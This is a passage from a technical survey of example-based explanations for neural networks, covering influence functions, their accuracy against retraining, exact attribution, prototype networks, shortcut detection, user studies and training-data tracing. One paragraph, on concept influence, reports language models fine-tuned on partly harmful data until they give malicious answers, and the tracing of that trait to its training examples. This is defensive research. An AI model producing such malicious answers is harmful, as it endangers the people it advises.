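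Removing a group of examples can also change the kind of data the model learns from. Koh and Liang did this deliberately with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data covered about 20,000 patients, but only 24 were children under 10, of whom 3 had returned. After the researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, 3 of the remaining 4 were children who had, and the model misjudged many children in the test set. The removed group was only a thousandth of the data but most of the evidence about children. Koh and Liang could find the cause with influence functions. For a child whom the model misjudged, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients had not revealed the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a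 child.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *MathaMAGICal*, with small language models trained on equal amounts of web text and arithmetic. Removing some of the web text raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57.1%, and the model solved 15 more of 200 test problems than after a random removal of the same size. That gain can't show that the web text was harmful, because the larger share of arithmetic could also explain it. Claims about what a whole source of data contributed depend on removing this much, though explanations of single decisions seldom do.

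### How well the estimates match retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression, a linear classifier. For a 2,616-parameter network that recognized handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. To retrain this network, they removed an image and continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch.

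Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. They then tested standard image networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives the rank correlation for the 40 training images with the most influence on the test image with the highest loss. The networks are listed roughly from shallowest to deepest.

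| Network | Digits, with weight decay | Digits, without | Photographs, with weight decay | Photographs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates were generally worse for deeper networks. Weight decay improved the estimates for every network on digits but worsened them for three of the five on photographs, so it does not reliably fix the problem. The quality of the estimates also depended on the query. For a test photograph with a typical loss, the correlation for ResNet50 with weight decay was 0.09 instead of 0.36.

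On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But retraining was a poor basis for comparison there. When they trained the original network for two more passes through the full dataset, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million would be hard to detect among changes of that size.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch to five sources. Two are approximation errors, which come from treating curves as straight lines and from solving only roughly for the inverse Hessian. The other three, which accounted for most of the mismatch, arise because the formula and retraining measure different things. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one the original network reached. Damping acts as a penalty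 on moving away from the existing parameters. And if the original network had not finished training, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer, which is unrelated to the missing example.

According to Bae and colleagues, influence functions estimate the proximal Bregman response function well. This function starts from the trained network and raises the loss on one training example, while penalizing changes to the network's other predictions and large changes to its parameters. For five networks trained on digits, influence estimates had correlations between −0.55 and 0.45 with retraining from scratch, and between 0.81 and 0.99 with the response function. Bae and colleagues removed training examples at random, and most random examples have tiny effects, which may be one reason why their results for retraining are even worse than those of Basu and colleagues. In *Revisiting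 the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) returned to the earlier experiments because they thought the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

The response function may even be the better target for explaining why a particular network made a decision, because it stays close to that network. But it doesn't support the conclusion viewers are most likely to draw, that the network would have decided differently if this clip had not been in its training data. That conclusion is about retraining, and these estimates predicted the effects of retraining poorly for deep networks.

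### Near-exact attribution

Newer tests remove random subsets instead of single examples, so that the effect is large enough to measure. Researchers draw many subsets, each perhaps 1% of the training data, and retrain the network without each one. The method being tested predicts the query's loss after each removal by summing the removed examples' scores. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, averaged over queries. It ranges from about 0 for a useless ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

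*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) scored close to 1 on this test. It fixes every random choice in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same data always produce the same network. Training is a series of small updates, so the method can apply the chain rule backwards through all of them to compute the derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight, without using the Hessian. This derivative is exact for that training run, and the method does not assume that training reached a minimum.

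When a random 1% of CIFAR-10 was removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier method scored 0.25. For a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods, including TRAK, did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell as more data were removed, up to the maximum of 20%, because it still extrapolates in a straight line, even though the slope is exact. In the example of the mean, it would still estimate +1 for the 6, not +2.625.

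Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For a small image network this is about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, less than TRAK needs to explain a single decision. For a model that took months to train, it is infeasible. MAGIC also requires the original training run, or the means to repeat it, and the training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not make the derivative jump. Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes had to modify standard training to achieve this. The method is therefore better suited to people who train a model than to those who only receive one.

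Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation needed to explain many decisions at once. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of queries as easily as a single query, so they estimate the scores for all the queries from a few well-chosen mixtures. With 50 passes for 500 queries on CIFAR-10, their method SPELL had a datamodeling score of 0.34. The exact method scored 0.91 but needed all 500 passes. On a language model, SPELL scored 0.39 and the exact method 0.995. SPELL did better than the other shortcuts they tried with the same number of passes, but it lost most of the accuracy that makes MAGIC attractive.

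Long training runs cause a more basic problem. In experiments with arithmetic, Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to all 30,518 training steps of a language model with 86 million parameters. The derivative grew by about half a percent with each step backward through training, until 44.7% of the influence scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting this growth produced usable numbers, but their datamodeling scores in two runs were only 0.17 and 0.22, statistically indistinguishable from chance. The method did work over short stretches. In a larger model, datamodeling scores for four stretches of 100 steps ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The influence scores for such a stretch explain what the model learned from the examples in those 100 steps, but not what it had learned before.

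Lee and colleagues also compared the rankings of the same blocks of training text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, so a block that was influential in one run was no more likely than any other to be influential in the next. If the same is true of video models, retraining one on the same clips with a new seed could produce a completely different list of influential clips for the same decision. The old list would still be correct for the old network, but a viewer would be mistaken to conclude from it that those clips are important for recognising onions in general.

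Broader patterns did carry over between runs, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts always over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. In a separate test, the model solved none of the 200 test problems after the worked examples were removed, but solved 148 after a random removal of the same size. Influence scores may therefore be more reliable for kinds of data than for the three individual clips an explanation would show.

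### The same outliers for many queries

Accurate scores can still make poor explanations, as the example of the mean shows. If the query's true value is y, the estimated effect of removing x is (1/3) × (3 − y) × (3 − x). For every y except 3, where all the estimates are zero, the 6 has the largest effect, then the 1, then the 2. The 6 comes first because the model fits it worst, which gives it the largest gradient.

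Networks have many parameters, so their rankings vary with the query, but some training examples still tend to rank highly for many queries, as Hanawa's group had found. Nematov and colleagues studied this tendency in a classifier of dogs and fish. They traced it to class outliers, which are training examples that are hard for the model to classify, often because they resemble another class. One example is a photograph of both a dog and a fish. For three of the four methods they tested, the images that appeared most often in explanations were ambiguous in this way and had a high loss.

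They measured the repetition by taking the explanations of two random queries and dividing the number of shared examples by the number of distinct examples across the two. For explanations of five images, the average was 0.56 for TracIn, which corresponds to sharing three or four of the five, and 0.14 for influence functions. Choosing at random from the 1,800 training images would have given almost zero.

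Relative influence, the fourth method, reduces an example's score if it affects the model as a whole. This cut the overlap to 0.03 and raised the average similarity between the examples and the query to 0.76, compared with 0.52 for influence functions. But relative influence did worse than influence functions in a second experiment, in which Nematov and colleagues relabelled text messages according to simple rules, such as "all French messages are spam", and left some exceptions. Once a model had learned this rule, a good explanation of its decision about a French message should consist mainly of French messages, whether they followed the rule or broke it. In five-message explanations, only 30% of the examples chosen by relative influence met the rule's condition, compared with 80% for influence functions, because the messages that revealed the rule also had a high loss.

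Filtering out every outlier would therefore discard some useful explanations. An ambiguous photograph may have shifted the boundary between dogs and fish, and it is a good explanation for another ambiguous photograph, though it explains very little about an ordinary picture of a dog. It might be better to reduce the penalty when the query itself has a high loss.

### Choosing a few examples to show

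Even with good scores and no outliers, the three highest-ranked examples may not be the best three to show. Each example is scored separately, so near-duplicates can take all three places, as they can when explaining by similar examples.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, deal with this by scoring a whole set of examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about the query without them. A trained network has fixed parameters and therefore no such uncertainty, so they substitute a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a variance. Two inputs are closely related in this model if the gradients of the network's output for them point in similar directions. In practice, they measure how much the uncertainty drops when the model learns only the chosen examples, which is a related quantity but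 easier to compute, and they build the set one example at a time.

Once an example has been chosen, a duplicate of it scores less. Suppose the variance at the query is 1 before training, and each observation has a noise variance of 1. An example that the model does not distinguish from the query lowers the variance to 1/2, and an identical second one lowers it to 1/3. An example's score is how much it reduces uncertainty, measured as half the logarithm of the variance, so the first scores ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 and the second scores ½ ln 1.5 ≈ 0.20. A different clip that scores 0.25 would then be chosen ahead of the duplicate, although the duplicate would have scored 0.35 by itself.

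The method was competitive with existing ones when tested by removing the chosen examples and retraining the model, and by searching for examples planted by an attacker. However, its scores describe the substitute model's uncertainty, not the network's decision. They also have no sign, so they can't show whether an example supported the decision or counted against it.

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* tests the selection step. It treats a selection as good if a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients is close to the query's gradient. The score is the squared length of the query's gradient divided by the squared error of this approximation, in decibels. A score of zero means that the examples approximate the query's gradient no better than a gradient of all zeros would, and higher is better. The experiments used three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion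 parameters and a pool of about 86,600 training examples. Common strategies, such as taking the examples with the highest influence, often scored worse than random selection.

This doesn't necessarily mean that random examples explain a decision better. The weights in the average can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the calculation can't shrink a gradient that is too long. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), and the explanation is a single example with the gradient (3, 0). The directions match exactly, but the squared error is 4 and the score is −6 decibels. An example with the shorter gradient (0.2, 0) has a squared error of 0.64 and scores about +2 decibels. High-loss outliers have long gradients, so the scoring rule accounts for some of their poor results. The study also included a check that didn't depend on reconstruction, in which the models were trained for one more step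 on the selected examples. Selections with better scores also tended to give more support to the original output.

The proposed alternative picks examples one at a time from the 100 most influential, weighing each one's influence against how well the selection would represent the rest of the 100. This makes better use of a small number of examples than taking the top of the list. But the resulting set leaves out some examples that score higher than ones it includes, so a display that labels it "the most influential clips" would be inaccurate.

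## Which part of the example mattered

The two red, round objects that Poché and colleagues describe are a counterexample to the 2019 argument's unstated assumption that an explanation free of perturbation artefacts is faithful. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a red ball "toy", and the explanation is a training photograph of another red ball. Nobody altered a pixel, and the training photograph may be the nearest one in the network's embedding space, but a viewer may still think the colour mattered when the model used the shape.

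### How many accounts fit the same examples

An account of a model's decision is a claim about which features the model used. An account is compatible with a set of examples if a model that worked that way would have given the query and the examples the labels they received. Examples usually don't show which features the model used, because they are compatible with several accounts and give the viewer no reason to prefer one of them.

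Many combinations of features can be compatible with the same examples. Suppose the query and the three training clips for "chopping onions" all show a fast knife movement, a wooden board and a steel counter, and the model gives the label whenever a clip has every feature in a particular combination of these. Any of the 2³ − 1 = 7 possible combinations would fit the examples. With ten shared features, there would be 1,023. More clips of the same kind don't narrow the possibilities, because a clip with all the shared features fits every combination.

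Heatmaps have a similar but smaller limitation. Highlighting the knife shows that it mattered rather than the counter but, as Hiley and colleagues complained, doesn't show whether its shape or its movement mattered. Highlighting the red ball wouldn't show whether its colour or its shape mattered either.

### Dodge's case against examples

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues against case-based explanation, which explains a model's decision by showing similar training examples. Dodge makes an exception for nearest-neighbour classifiers and models close to them, which do decide by looking up similar cases.

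One of Dodge's four arguments is that people seem to dislike such explanations. The studies behind it mostly used written descriptions of people, in decisions such as those about loans or reoffending. Comparing a person with a few strangers may seem unfair in a way that comparing cooking clips would not. Disliking an explanation also doesn't show that it is unfaithful. A more worrying finding, from a study by van der Waa and colleagues that Dodge cites, is that examples seemed to persuade people to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong.

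Dodge also thinks that neighbours are only weakly linked in meaning. A step of a given length may change the label near the decision boundary but never does far from it. Missing features make distance even less meaningful. If an insurer's data leave out drinking habits, two drivers who look alike in the data may be very different risks. Measuring distance in the model's own embedding space, as Poché and colleagues recommend, partly answers these objections. A model that never received drinking habits can't have used them, and the explanation only has to describe the model. But the point about the boundary applies to embeddings too, and a viewer who sees only the two photographs has to guess why their embeddings are close.

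The most serious objection is that a few examples are too little evidence to show how a model decides. In one of Dodge's examples, the training data contained 10 people identical to a defendant, of whom 6 had reoffended, which is weak support for predicting that the defendant will reoffend. In an earlier study, Dodge and others found that explanations of this kind contradicted the prediction for 16% of the test data, because fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted label. This happened partly because the explanations compared people's recorded features and ignored how the model represented them. Searching among embeddings should produce fewer contradictions, but it would still use a handful of cases to support a claim about how the model decides. Dodge calls this proof by example, a known fallacy, and concludes that examples describe a decision without showing how the system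 reached it. This seems right for similar examples. Influential examples do support a causal claim, which can be tested by retraining, but the claim is about whole training examples, not their features.

The designer also needs access to the training data and permission to show examples from it. If a robot botches a delivery, the customer probably shouldn't see other customers' deliveries, and removing the names may not hide who those customers are. For similar examples, the designer could search a separate collection that people have agreed to share. There is no good way around the problem for influential examples, because they have to be actual training data.

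Dodge's underlying complaint is that examples leave out the decision boundary. One alternative that Dodge considers better is to tell a defendant that the model would have predicted reoffending if the defendant had been a different age. Producing that statement requires changing the age and running the model again, whereas Hiley and colleagues preferred examples because they leave the input unaltered.

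### A shortcut nobody suspects

The gap matters most when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't already suspect it. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on this signal, they added it to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network a shortcut model if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal, and a sound model if fewer than 10% did.

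They ranked training images with influence functions. They computed these on a linear model that imitated the network, so some of the failures may come from the imitation. When the query contained the signal, more of a shortcut model's top-ranked training images contained it too, and a user who knew about the tag could have found it. But the share of top-ranked images from the correct class also rose, which makes a shortcut model look more trustworthy. For queries without the signal, this share didn't differ detectably between shortcut and sound models.

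Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
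|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Influential images produced a median of 3 in every condition. Without a warning, they lowered the ratings of the shortcut model and the sound model equally. Heatmaps did a little better, since the sound model got a higher median than the shortcut model. Only concept scores combined with a warning led people to reject the shortcut model. These scores measure how strongly a label depends on a concept that the user has to supply, such as the tag.

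Adebayo and colleagues argue that influential images fail because a user would have to choose a query that contains the tag and then notice the tag in the top-ranked images too. To choose that query, the user must already have some suspicion of the tag.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain the information, even if people miss it. For each signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 sound ones on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to guess from a single explanation which kind of model it came from, and tested it on the remaining 60 models. With influential examples from TracIn, the classifier was right between 67.5% and 88.7% of the time, depending on the images and the signal, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps from integrated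 gradients, it was right between 71.7% and 100% of the time. The classifier beat guessing even on images that lacked the signal and belonged to unaffected classes, where a person would probably see nothing wrong. But it had learned from labelled explanations of models with that same signal, so building one requires knowing the signal in advance, which an unsuspecting viewer of three training clips does not.

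### Narrowing the accounts with contrasting examples

The onion clips shared all three features, so seven accounts remained possible. Clips that lack some of the features can rule out accounts if the display gives the model's own label for each clip.

| Clip added | Model's label | Account or accounts excluded | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast knife, wooden board, tiled counter | Chopping onions | Every combination with the steel counter | 3 |
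| No knife, wooden board, steel counter | Kneading dough | The board alone | 2 |
| Fast knife, plastic board, steel counter | Chopping onions | Movement together with the board | 1 |

Only the knife movement is left. The model has run only on real clips, so this answer needs no masking or gradients. The viewer now has to compare six clips instead of three, which takes some effort.

A result this clear depends on a complete list of features and a dataset that contains the right clips. Real clips, like natural counterfactuals, seldom differ in just one respect. The clip of someone kneading dough also contains dough, and the model may have used the absence of dough from the query. A viewer who never thought of background blur would leave it off the list, and comparing knives and counters would never reveal it.

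### Adding words

Kanehira and Harada (2018), in *Learning to Explain with Complemental Examples*, also consider examples inadequate alone, because people can interpret them in more than one way, so they add a verbal reason. For a photograph of a bird, their system might give "because throat color is white" with a set of examples. The classifier stays fixed while three other networks learn to explain it. An explainer picks the attribute, a selector picks ten examples, and a reasoner predicts the classifier's label from both. Training favours sets of examples from which the reasoner predicts that label when given the chosen attribute but not when given a different one.

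For the red ball, a suitable set might contain a blue ball labelled "toy" and a red brick labelled "building material". This set leads to "toy" if the reason is "because it is round" and to "building material" if the reason is "because it is red". Another red ball would lead to "toy" with either reason, so Kanehira and Harada reject simply choosing the nearest example.

In two tests without human participants, the reasoner's label matched the classifier's for 73.8% of photographs when the question was whether pictures were attractive, and for 59.8% in the test with 200 bird species. The attribute value was correct for only 43.6% of the birds, although random choice would have been correct for 12.5%.

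This method masks nothing and needs no gradients once the networks are trained, but someone has to label the attributes of every image used for training or as an example. Its explanations can also be false, and better accuracy would not fix this, because the explainer receives the input and the label, and training rewards it for giving a reason that leads to the label. If every round toy in the data were also red, "because it is red" could earn the same reward as "because it is round", even if the classifier used shape. The words are still useful because they show the viewer which explanation the system proposes.

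### Matching parts with parts

Prototype networks for images narrow down the location by comparing regions instead of whole pictures. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, examine ProtoPNet, a well-known network of this type from 2019. It reaches a decision in four steps:

1. Convert the image into a grid of embeddings, one for each region.
2. Compare every embedding z in the grid with every stored prototype p.
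3. Keep each prototype's highest score anywhere in the grid.
4. Compute the label scores from weighted sums of these highest scores.

The score in the second step is

s(z, p) = log [ (‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε) ]

where ‖z − p‖ is the Euclidean distance and ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.0001, for example, the score is about 9.2 at a distance of 0, 2.4 at 0.1 and 0.7 at 1, so only very close matches count for much. Late in training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest embedding of a region from a training image of the same class. A viewer can then see the prototype as a piece of a real photograph.

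These matches determine the label, unlike those found by a search added after training. The explanation needs no masking or gradients. But the display now needs a rectangle or heatmap to show which region matched, and the builders have to design the network this way from the start.

Knowing which region matched a prototype still doesn't explain why it matched. Hoffmann and colleagues changed the pixels of bird photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, to make the network find a prototype in the wrong place. In one case, it matched a prototype of a bird's head with the bird's stomach. They tested 200 correctly classified photographs and could move at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of them with one network and 93% with another. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced these figures to 34% and 27%, but accuracy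 on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 points.

A second experiment is more relevant to normal use, since few people will tamper with a query like this. The researchers applied heavy JPEG compression to the training images of half the 200 bird species, and the networks learned to rely on the traces that compression leaves. They classified 80 to 82% of test images correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 45 to 50% when none were. The matches looked sensible on compressed photographs, but the scores dropped sharply on uncompressed versions of the same pictures. A viewer would have credited the bird's shape or colouring. This is the same problem as with the red ball, except that most people can't see the feature involved. Compressing images of all species at random during training made the scores more stable but didn't remove the problem.

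Nauta and colleagues tried to find out why two regions match. According to Poché and colleagues, this method alters a property of the query, such as its hue or shape, and records how the similarity score changes. That would directly address the question about the red ball. But computing the explanation then requires altering the input again, and a strangely coloured ball may score lower just because it is strange.

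### Marking the training images

A heatmap over the training example could show which part of it mattered without altering the query. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) score each training image by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query's, the measure that did best in Hanawa's tests. They then compute how sensitive that score is to each pixel of the training image and display the result over the image. The heatmap depends on the query. For a training image of a person and a dog, it marked the person when the query was labelled "person" and the dog when the query was labelled "dog".

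To test the method on a shortcut, the researchers put a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows. The trained network often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one such photograph, Grad-CAM marked mainly the sheep and couldn't mark the square, because the photograph didn't contain one. The most influential training image showed a sheep with the square, and its heatmap marked the square.

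This partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, since nobody had to pick a query that contained the signal. But the researchers had planted the square themselves, no users took part, and most shortcuts are harder to see. Background blur or compression would affect a large area, and a viewer would have to guess what was special about that area.

The method masks neither the query nor the training image, but it does alter the training image slightly. Bacha and George average each heatmap over up to 50 copies of the image with random noise added, which makes the heatmap clearer. To validate the heatmaps, they kept only the most strongly marked pixels of a training image, filled the rest with the dataset's average, trained the network on the result for one step, and measured the query's loss. When they kept 20% of the pixels, the loss fell by 0.078 if those were the most strongly marked and rose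 by 0.083 if they were chosen at random. Marked pixels did significantly better than random ones at every level tested from 10 to 60%.

The random results, though, are hard to explain if only the amount of remaining evidence matters. Keeping 10% of the pixels lowered the loss by 0.083, and keeping 20% raised it by the same amount. So filling in the removed pixels may have affected the test, as it does when researchers delete pixels to score ordinary heatmaps.

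For video, the drawback would also be visible in the display, because three training clips with colours over them no longer look like the model's input. The viewer gets a more precise explanation but loses much of the benefit claimed in premise 4.

### Tracing a concept to its training data

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, who work on language models, object that a list of influential texts does not tell a reader what made each one important. They replace the query's loss in the influence formula with the strength of a concept. A concept is a direction v in the embedding space of one layer, and its strength for the query is v·a(q), where a(q) is the query's embedding. The score of training example z is

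∇(v·a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Dividing this quantity by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the concept's strength would change if z were removed. The method uses only gradients and does not alter any input.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned language models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as a mixture of good and bad medical advice. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the models. This reduced malicious answers more effectively than ranking by ordinary influence functions. Both methods took about 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples. A faster version, which only measures how strongly that direction is present in each training text, took 57 seconds but sometimes failed when the harmful texts were unlike the trait, as with mistakes in school mathematics.

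Kowal and colleagues also grouped the influential texts by topic, using a network that splits embeddings into narrower features. In response to one query about revenge, the model recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions picked out texts about legal terms, tax relief and, less explicably, culinary experiences. Concept influence picked out texts about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The researchers prefer the second list because it fits the trait they asked about. But legal terms may partly explain this particular answer, which contained a good deal of legal-sounding language.

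A researcher also has to choose the concept. For the onion clip, they would have to suspect the steel counter before they could define a direction for steel counters and find the training clips that strengthened it. Those clips would show where the network learned about steel counters, but not whether the label "chopping onions" depended on the counter. Checking that would again require an altered copy of the query clip.

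## Showing an explanation in the same form as the input

According to premise 4, examples have the advantage that people can view them just as they view the query input. This advantage shouldn't be limited to video, and most of the evidence about how useful it is comes from photographs, sound, sensor signals and text.

### Two kinds of display

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, express the difference between heatmaps and examples in two short formulas. Let x be the query input and e the explanation, and let g be a function that turns data into a picture. A heatmap display is

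g(x) + g(e)

where the plus sign means laying the second picture over the first. An example display is

g(E)

where E is a set of other inputs, which g draws just as it would draw the query.

g leaves a photograph almost unchanged, but it draws a heartbeat recording as the familiar jagged line and a sound as a waveform. A heatmap needs this step because its colours have to lie on a picture, whereas someone could explain a sound by playing similar ones. The designer of a heatmap also has to decide how to draw e, which is usually a list of scores, by choosing the colours, their range and their opacity. Examples add nothing new to draw, so anyone who can read the query can read the explanation.

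The second formula also has a gap, because the query x doesn't appear in g(E). Viewers have to work out for themselves what connects the examples with the query, whereas in a heatmap the position of a score shows which part of the query it belongs to.

### What people prefer

Jeyakumar and colleagues tested the displays on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where 455 people made 4,970 choices. For each choice, participants saw an input, the model's label and explanations from two randomly chosen methods, and picked the better explanation. The models recognised objects in small photographs, judged whether tweets were positive or negative, recognised spoken words, and sorted heartbeats into five types. The examples were the training items with the highest cosine similarity to the input at a late layer of the model. For sound, the researchers made videos that played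 each recording while a bar moved across its waveform.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, out of those that included it. If there were no preference, every figure would be close to 50. Anchor is related to LIME and looks for a few parts of the input that are enough to determine the label. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM.

| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
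|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| Gradient heatmap | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |

Participants preferred examples by a wide margin for everything except text, which counts against Dodge's claim that people dislike cases. The results are weaker evidence against masking. Jeyakumar and colleagues left LIME and Anchor out of the sound and heartbeat tests because they couldn't adapt them well enough to represent them fairly, and the version of SHAP they used there relies on gradients rather than masking. Only the photograph and tweet tests therefore compare examples with masking, and their results point in opposite directions. On photographs, LIME, which alters the image, and Grad-CAM++, which doesn't, scored too close to separate,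 with margins of error of 4.5 points. Participants saw only the finished heatmaps from these two methods, which don't show whether the input was altered.

A faithful explanation can also lose a preference vote. Jeyakumar and colleagues noticed that heatmaps sometimes marked the sky around an aeroplane, the silence in a recording or the flat stretches between heartbeats, and they think this made heatmaps less popular. But if the model did rely on the sky, the heatmap was right, and someone who preferred a training photograph of another aeroplane in a similar sky would have chosen an explanation that didn't reveal this flaw in the model.

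The heartbeat result needs particular caution because the researchers doubted that the average participant could read the traces. Participants still chose examples 84.8% of the time. The retrieved signals often matched the query's noise and its position in the recording window, so a person could see the likeness without knowing anything about hearts.

### Why text is the exception

Jeyakumar and colleagues attribute LIME's success with tweets to its display, which marks each important word as positive or negative and usually matched people's intuition. Text is also already divided into words, whereas LIME has to divide a photograph into segments first. Masking alone can't explain LIME's success, because Anchor also alters the text and came last. Anchor's entire explanation for why a tweet was classified as positive could be a neutral word such as "with".

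The examples were also worse. The nearest photographs often showed the same kind of object in a similar position and at a similar size, but the nearest tweets could seem unrelated to the query. This may be partly because a network that only separates positive tweets from negative ones doesn't need to distinguish tweets about cooking from tweets about football, an effect Hanawa's group had found with images. Two tweets could then have similar embeddings because both are cheerful. The match would fairly reflect how the network treats them but look poor to a reader.

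Reading also takes longer than looking, because a person can take in four photographs almost at once but has to read four texts one after another. A highlight leaves the words under it legible, so an explanation laid over the input hides less of a text than of a picture. These reasons are only plausible, since the study used one set of short tweets and one task. Longer texts would probably make examples even more tiring to compare.

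### Matching text word for word

One way to avoid examples that look unrelated is to search for training text with the same wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a search for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. For one of these models, the data consist of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, far too many for influence functions. OLMoTrace starts from a finished response and takes five steps:

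1. Find the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, up to one stretch for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten training passages for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
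4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the whole response.

The first step is fast because the program has already sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. The second step ranks stretches higher for having rare words as well as for being long. For example, if four tokens each make up 1% of the data, the product of their frequencies is 0.00000001. For five tokens at 5% each, it is about 0.0000003, so the shorter stretch ranks first. The first three steps, which need the most computation, took about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens.

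The display combines both of Jeyakumar's approaches by highlighting the matching words in the response and showing the training passages as ordinary text. In one case, OLMo stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. A user could open a matching document, follow the link to the original web page and judge whether the source was reliable.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching passage did not necessarily cause the response, and that users shouldn't treat it as supporting evidence or a citation. The model may have learned the fact from a page that words it differently, and a false statement can also have an exact match, because training data contain mistakes. The search never runs the model, so it avoids perturbation artefacts. But like nearest neighbours in raw pixels, the matches describe the data and not the model, so the search would return the same passages for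 any other model that gave the same response.

Differences in wording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming identifiers, such as variable names. Each new name interrupts a match. OLMoTrace beat another method on windows of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. On windows longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than that method on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because the matching fragments between new names were short and appeared in many documents.

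### Whether examples help people judge a decision

People may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested directly whether explanations help people judge a network's decisions. They showed 320 lay users photographs with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some groups also saw a heatmap, and one group saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap marked the most prominent object without using the network that made the decision. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

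| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
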